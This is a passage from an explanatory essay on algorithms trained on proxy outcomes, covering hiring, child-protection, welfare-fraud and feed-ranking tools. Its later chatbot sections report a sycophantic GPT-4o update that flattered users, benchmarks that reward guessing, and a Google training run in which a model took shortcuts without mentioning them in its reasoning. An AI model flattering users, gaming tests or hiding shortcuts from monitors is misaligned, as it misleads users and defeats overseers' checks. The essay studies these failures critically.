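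### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over these tools is still undecided. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software.

On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California law even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran the tools from its California headquarters. It also accepted that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. One plaintiff alleges that the tools use gaps in employment as a proxy feature for illness.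 The court allowed that claim but dismissed one about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it. The court will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

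The dispute concerns Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Their descriptions refer to how well documents match, which is different from how well someone does the job. The plaintiffs allege that the tools reflect employers' biases and flawed training data, but the court has not ruled on that, or on whether people with high scores are better workers. If Workday or its customers argue that the tools predict an employment outcome, a defence Barocas and Selbst described, the court will have to decide which outcomes are close enough to good work to count.

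## Child protection and benefit fraud: agency decisions in place of abuse and deceit

In child protection and benefit fraud, the agency that uses a risk score also helps to produce the outcome that the score predicts, unlike a court, which does not make the arrests its risk scores predict. A child welfare office chooses which families to investigate and asks judges to remove children, and a benefits office chooses which claims to examine and reject. A model trained on these decisions may learn the agency's usual choices along with the signs of abuse or fraud, and it will look accurate as long as the agency keeps making those choices.

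### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help staff respond to reports of child maltreatment. The county must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. Call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate other reports, mostly of less severe neglect, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. The score draws on the child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records of the people named in the report.

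The developers, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, wanted to predict what would happen to each child if the county did nothing. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that no such data existed because the county had investigated about half of the reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to train a model on, and official findings of neglect had no meaningful definition. The team instead built two models to predict other outcomes within two years. One predicted whether someone would report a child again if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care if it did. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

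The county dropped the first model in late 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high score could simply reflect parents in a custody dispute who kept calling the hotline. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so the model overrepresented Black children. Screeners found its high scores less convincing than the removal model's. When the team checked both models against hospital injury records, the first added nothing to the removal model.

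Removing a child from home is a more serious event than a phone call, but it happens only if a caseworker seeks it and a court orders it. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge a valid concern that the model may predict the system's response instead of the danger to the child.

### Removal after an investigation, harm without one

An investigation can also change what happens to a child. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 children with identical records, picks 60 at random and helps their families. Suppose also that 30 per cent of such children come to harm without help, and 10 per cent with it. Six of the 60 and 12 of the other 40 will then come to harm, so a model trained on all 100 records will estimate the risk at 18 per cent. A screener who wants to know the risk of doing nothing needs the 30 per cent figure.

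Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. One solution is to train the model only on children the county did not investigate. If Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation and X is the recorded information, then:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, not investigated]

As with the serviced machines, this assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That is doubtful here, because the data may lack details that screeners hear in a call.

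Analysts can easily overlook the problem when they have a language model write the code. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for predictions of this kind. Without a hint, none of the child welfare programs from the first six models corrected for past decisions, and only 23 per cent of those from the five newer models did. In 57 per cent of the newer models' responses, the written explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. Nearly all the programs were correct when the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure.

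Allegheny's removal model uses the opposite group. The developers trained and tested version 2 on 45,801 records of children the county had investigated, out of 82,211, so it estimates:

P(removal | X, investigated)

This keeps the hotline's past choices from determining the label directly, but the label still depends on the later choices of caseworkers and judges. It also doesn't measure what the screener has to decide, which is whether to investigate. For example, a child may be in serious danger from a violent relative whom a caseworker could persuade to move out in one visit. An accurate model would give that child a low score because an investigation would not lead to removal, even though the child badly needs the visit.

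### Disability as a predictor of removal

In March 2023, the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reported that the tool had used data on mental health diagnoses and disability benefits. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union had found that a family's use of county behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. According to Fortune (2023), the county said it used data linked to disability because they helped to predict a child's removal from home.

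That defence does not settle the matter, because if caseworkers remove children from disabled parents too readily, disability will predict removal even if those parents are no more likely to harm their children. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in disability and child welfare, told the Associated Press that there was no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. The county also argued that disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. That could justify using data about the child, but it is a weaker reason to use data about the parents.

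The same article described Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities. They took their baby to hospital after she stopped drinking from her bottle, and the county placed her in foster care. Doctors later diagnosed a disorder that can affect her sense of taste, and she continued to struggle with eating in foster care, according to the family's lawyer. A model trained on her record would count a warning about her as correct, whether or not the removal was justified.

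Nobody outside the county knows what score the tool gave her, if any. According to NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county says it does not share scores beyond call screening. WPXI (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026 a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed. The Justice Department had also begun to investigate whether the tool discriminated against disabled people, but it has announced no result.

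### Checking the scores against hospital records

To look for evidence of harm from outside the child welfare agency, the developers linked the county's reports to records from the children's hospital that treats most local children. The table gives odds ratios from the 2019 version of this check. A ratio of 1.5 means the odds of a hospital visit after a report were 1.5 times as high for children in the tool's high-risk group as for other reported children.

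| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers included cancer as a placebo test because maltreatment does not cause it. If high scores also predicted cancer, the scores might reflect poor health or frequent hospital use instead of danger at home. Scores were not significantly linked to cancer among all children, but they were among children who were not Black. That weakens the comparison for this group, although cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise.

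*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) compared children in the top 5 per cent of scores with those in the bottom half. The rates of injury from abuse were 2.0 and 0.2 per 1,000, and the scores had no link with cancer, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. This gap is much wider than the one shown by the odds ratios above, partly because the comparison leaves out children whose scores fell between these two groups.

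These results are good evidence that the score measures more than the agency's habits. The evidence is weaker for Black children, whose high scores were less closely linked to injury. This may be because removals of Black children depend less on physical danger, or because Black children with lower scores also had many injuries, which would reduce the ratio.

Hospital records are also a proxy. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites studies indicating that doctors may be more likely to suspect abuse when a child is Black and to miss it when a child is White. The tool mainly informs decisions about neglect. A child who is left alone or underfed may never have an injury that needs treatment, so the check against hospital records provides little evidence of whether the score identifies these children.

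### How screeners used the score

Soon after the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to show some scores that differed from those the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether screeners followed the tool blindly. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. The study shows that screeners could compensate for faulty inputs, but it does not show whether they could recognise a correctly calculated score that reflected the agency's bias.

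*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Associated Press, April 2022) reported a Carnegie Mellon University team's finding that staff disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. Acting alone, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. Screeners had reduced this gap by overriding the tool, according to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The county called the research "hypothetical", since the tool never acts alone.

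Some of the disagreement between screeners and the tool came from the choice of outcome to predict. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes research in which screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the tool's risk prediction. A screener may reasonably decline to investigate a minor complaint about a family with a long record, even if the county is likely to remove a child from that family within two years.

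### The developers' defence

Like supporters of risk scores in court, Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the tool with staff working without one. Before 2016, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points after staff began using the tool. The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The overall gap in investigations later widened, but the reduction lasted among families with high scores.

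These findings are compatible with the Carnegie Mellon research, because a tool can produce larger racial gaps than the staff who use it and still make those staff more consistent.

The evidence that decisions became more accurate is less convincing. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a missed case whenever the county declined to investigate a report and then removed a child within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 per cent for White children and 11 per cent for Black children. This measure counts every removed child as maltreated. The researchers admit that some were not, but argue that the tool probably did not change how often this happens. The measure also falls automatically when the county investigates more high-scoring families, even if the investigations help nobody. Two of the three researchers built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells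 data analysis.

*Better Together?* (Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support from a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere. Child protection teams had randomised access to the tool's scores, and the paper reports that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The tool was trained to predict removal, but the experiment measured injuries, an outcome outside the agency's control. An imperfect proxy can therefore still help people protect children, at least when the decisions are left to them. Allegheny's system, by contrast, sends high-scoring cases to investigation by default.

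In 2022, Oregon dropped a tool inspired by Allegheny County's, but Allegheny has kept its own. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the estimated likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". An older version described the outcome more accurately as placement outside the home.

### Children the agency does not see

A child receives a score only after someone contacts the hotline, so unreported abuse is a hidden outcome. The hospital check covered only reported children, so it cannot reveal this abuse either.

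Even after a report, agencies have less data on families who rarely use public services. Suppose two fathers have the same addiction. One gets treatment through a county programme and the other pays for a private clinic. The first father's treatment can raise his child's score, but the second father's may be missing from the county's records. Coston notes that critics have asked whether such tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

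The missing records can also affect the advice screeners receive. Under version 2, the tool recommended no investigation if every child in the report was at least 12 and the highest score was below 11. A teenager in a wealthy, violent home could meet both conditions. The developers warned that a lack of later contact with the agency does not prove a child is safe, but a child whom the county never removes still counts as a negative case under the label.

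### Benefit fraud in the United Kingdom

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot pay their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud in these requests before it pays out, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each.

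Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which is seldom evident from claim records. Coston reports that the department instead used inaccuracy as the outcome, which includes honest mistakes. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. The first group also makes 20 honest mistakes and the second makes 80, perhaps because more of its members struggle with English or have complicated circumstances. A model that predicted inaccuracy perfectly would flag 40 claims in the first group and 100 in the second, and the department would count every flag as correct, even though both groups made the same number of fraudulent claims.

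The department's own habits may also have influenced the data. It trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority, and staff had chosen which claims to refer.

An internal analysis from February 2024 found that the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud detection model selected people at different rates by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim, and the model does not reject anyone by itself.

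As with New York City's hiring audits, selection rates alone cannot show whether the model was right. Comparing how many flagged claims caseworkers reject would only partly help, because caseworkers belong to the same department and may reject a claim for a mistake as well as a lie. Investigators could learn more by examining a random sample of claims, much as tax authorities audit random returns, and recording deceit and error separately.

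The disparities persisted in the department's 2025 assessment, which found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove such disparities before adopting a model. Its Smart Check system scored welfare applications to decide which ones deserved investigation. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint account of the project. The city trained the model on the results of past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age. The first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the team changed the weight given to each past case in training, which reduced the gap in tests.

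The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it performed no better than caseworkers. The city ended the project.

Reweighting could make the model's errors more equal on old cases, but it could not correct an investigator's mistaken finding or supply results for people nobody had investigated. The pilot also relied on city staff to decide which flags were wrong, so its measure of bias reflected how the model's flags differed from their judgement.

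City and national officials would not learn from these labels how an investigation harms an innocent person. If a British claimant waits an extra week for an advance and cannot buy food, the record may show only that the claim was accurate. DWP's 2025 assessment did consider how the model affects when people are paid, but that check is separate from training, which gives the delay no weight. To count this harm, a benefits office would have to record how long each cleared claimant waited and ask what they went without.

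## Social media feeds and chatbots: clicks, approval and test scores in place of benefit

Social media companies and chatbot developers try to raise the outcomes they measure, whereas the hospital tool only predicted patients' costs. The outcome of interest is benefit to the user, and the proxy outcomes are clicks, approval and test scores. Social media companies pick posts that people are likely to react to, and chatbot developers train their models to write answers that users or automatic graders will rate highly. Both then check the figures and adjust their systems again.

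This constant adjustment can widen the gap between the measured outcome and the actual benefit. Suppose people approve of both accurate and flattering chatbot answers. While the chatbot makes many obvious mistakes, training it on approval will mostly make it more accurate. Once those mistakes are gone, flattery may be the easier way to win more approval. Ratings can then keep rising while the answers get worse.

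### Ranking posts by predicted reactions

People on Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained, but that goal is too vague to determine which post should come next. They therefore predict specific reactions. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A ranking of this kind gives each post a score:

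Score = Σ wₖ × P(reaction k)

Here wₖ is the weight the company gives to each type of reaction. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code published by Twitter in which a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 4 per cent chance of liking an insulting political post and a 1 per cent chance of replying. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the political post 0.31, so the political post ranks first. If both reactions counted as 1, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.101 against 0.05.

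### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. They reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

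The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied among the newest tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger readers felt after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
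| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking therefore showed people political tweets that were angrier and more hostile than the newest ones, and that they wanted less. Whom they chose to follow does not explain the difference, because the newest tweets came from accounts they followed. Experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so it was working by the company's own measure.

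Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 collected for that person. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from the other side. People might enjoy such a feed more but hear less from those who disagree with them.

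The researchers then tried a small change to the feed, showing the tweet without hostility when a person wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

These simulated feeds could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side that people would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effects on political hostility between two weeks and three months after it began. That experiment could not capture how a ranking changes what people choose to post.

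### Which reactions mislead the ranking

Some reactions seem to be better guides than others. Epstein and colleagues collected the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values the users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 would mean they were opposite.

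The users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Likes and reposts correlated with users' values in both parties, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions, but X weights them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a feedback loop, as patrol records can, in which people argue with posts they dislike and then see more of them.

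The researchers have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. If replies do cause it, X could reduce the mismatch by giving them less weight while still using engagement data.

### The chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

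OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

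| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

OpenAI believes that something like this happened. In its early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's accounts describe no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal.

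The update generally scored well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training, so it had the weakness that Passi and Barocas described in held-back test data.

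People who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although the company had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. Managers had to weigh the good figures against the testers' unease, and they released the update, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

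By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from early use. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release because of a model's behaviour even if user trials went well, and would consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

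In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help when flattery has consequences the user later notices, such as the failure of a business plan the chatbot had praised. It will help less if the user never learns that the advice was bad, or enjoys the flattery for years.

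### Why test scores reward guessing

Developers also judge their models by how many questions they answer correctly on standard tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

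Part of the problem begins when a model first learns from a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that.

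Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being correct. One model outputs "I don't know" for those 40, and the other always guesses.

| | Admits not knowing | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
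| Score losing 1 point per wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| Score losing 9 points per wrong answer | 60 | −200 |

Without a penalty for false answers, the model that gives 30 of them scores higher. Training that raises this score will therefore favour guessing whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could apparently score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

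They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a chance p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer loses one point, and with 90 per cent it loses nine, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of existing tests to adopt this rule. They think separate tests for false answers would have little effect while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

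The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary scoring, but not how much of models' actual guessing that scoring causes. The proposed rule also penalizes all errors equally, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose of medicine, just as a burnt patch of grass and a destroyed town each counted as one fire in PG&E's label. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties would ideally reflect the harm a mistake might do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

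### How often a leading model guesses

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to guess)

In the example above, the rate would be zero for the model that declines to guess and 100 per cent for the one that always guesses. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent at its maximum effort setting, which lets the model do the most work on each answer. Yet only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gave a higher share of correct answers on the same test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A ranking by accuracy would put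 GPT-6.2 Astra near the top but would not show its tendency to guess.

The hallucination rate does not measure how much of this guessing comes from the way OpenAI scores answers in training. Most of a model's answers can be true even when its rate is high. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest gives wrong answers to about 6 per cent of all questions. One that answers 40 per cent correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest gives wrong answers to nearly 7 per cent. Someone choosing a model needs to know both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

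### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Models can also raise a score by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read that reasoning to catch shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

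The model had not become more honest or better behaved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If those features reflect the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a decrease.

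This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### The case for clicks and ratings

Clicks and ratings have advantages. A platform collects them automatically, while surveys interrupt people and produce far fewer answers, which makes those answers harder to predict. Economists also tend to trust what people do over what they say, because stated preferences may not match behaviour, as when a user asks for serious news and then scrolls past it.

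These data from feeds and chatbots are partly informative. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, and the likes and reposts that Epstein and colleagues recorded agreed with people's values. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users' reactions can also reveal problems that test scores miss. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. It seemed very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, but most user feedback was negative. This is one writer's impression, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more to do to make its models "nice to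 work with". A developer that responded to the GPT-4o episode by ignoring users' approval would miss such warnings.

Companies can combine engagement data with survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep returning, so it need not conflict with a platform's business. Engagement still has far more influence on the rankings.

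Surveys, clicks and thumbs-up ratings all come from the user, so they may not capture harm to other people. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a user that a friend has betrayed them, the user may give the answer a thumbs-up, and the friend has no way to rate it.

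## Checking a proxy against a better measurement

The most direct way to test a proxy outcome is to measure the outcome of interest, or something closer to it, for at least some cases. The 2019 hospital study used chronic conditions and blood tests to check predictions of cost, and Allegheny County's developers used injury records to check predictions of removal. Other organisations can do the same if they find a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's faults.

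### The audit step by step

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of Chicago's business school, sets out this comparison as a procedure. It draws on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In that work, models trained on the wrong outcome were far more common than models trained on the right outcome that predicted it badly for some groups.

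An organisation starts by listing its models. For each one, it writes down the outcome of interest and the label, which the playbook calls the ideal target and the actual target. The people who use a model often don't know its label. In the playbook's example, the head of a hospital team says that a tool predicts risk, and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical costs. The playbook lists several other mismatches in health care:

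| Tool | Outcome of interest | Label | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Missed-appointment model | A patient's choice not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
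| Disease prediction | The start of a disease | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies between doctors and hospitals |

The auditor then finds a measure of the outcome of interest, M, that is independent of the label, and checks whether it is equal across groups at each score:

E[M | R, group A] = E[M | R, group B]

In practice, this means sorting people by score into bins, such as percentiles, and plotting the average of M in each bin with a separate line for each group. A gap between the lines indicates label bias, as it did in the 2019 hospital study. The playbook recommends repeating the comparison with several measures, because each has its own faults.

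The right comparison also depends on the decision. Places in a care management programme are scarce, so giving one to a healthy patient takes it from a sick one. A first look by an emergency doctor takes few resources, so the main concern in triage is how many critical cases the tool misses. At one large academic hospital, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the auditors searched for them in patients' records. The usual triage index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients, although the playbook gives no figures.

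If the audit finds a gap, the organisation retrains the model on a label closer to the outcome of interest, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the people each version selects. NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* describes how Obermeyer presented the playbook to NCQA, which assesses the quality of American health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers hospital readmission models, also includes a check on whether the label is a suitable proxy. The playbook's examples come from organisations that worked with its team, so they do not show how well others would carry out the audit alone.

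When no suitable label exists, an organisation can collect one or stop using the model. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. A model that treated untested patients as healthy would have missed people who rarely saw a doctor. So the partner trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

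The kits can show whether those high scores were correct, but not whether the model wrongly gave other untested patients low scores. To find that out, the partner would have to send some kits to patients chosen at random.

### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already collects this kind of evidence. Each year it chooses between 13,500 and 15,500 tax returns at random and checks almost every line. It selects returns for ordinary audits by confidential methods, and carried out 780,627 of these audits on returns for 2014, about 0.5 per cent of all returns.

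In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of audit. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated the racial gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it, and tested this approach on North Carolina voter records that include race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

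By the study's preferred calculation, about 70 per cent of the gap came from unequal audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit. This credit supports low- and middle-income workers, and the IRS pays it in cash if it exceeds the tax they owe. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others.

The gap might have been justified if Black claimants underpaid more tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because they cover only the returns the IRS chose to examine. The random audits supply the missing information. If k is the amount a person underpaid, then:

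P(audit | race, k) = P(k | audited, race) × P(audit | race) / P(k | race)

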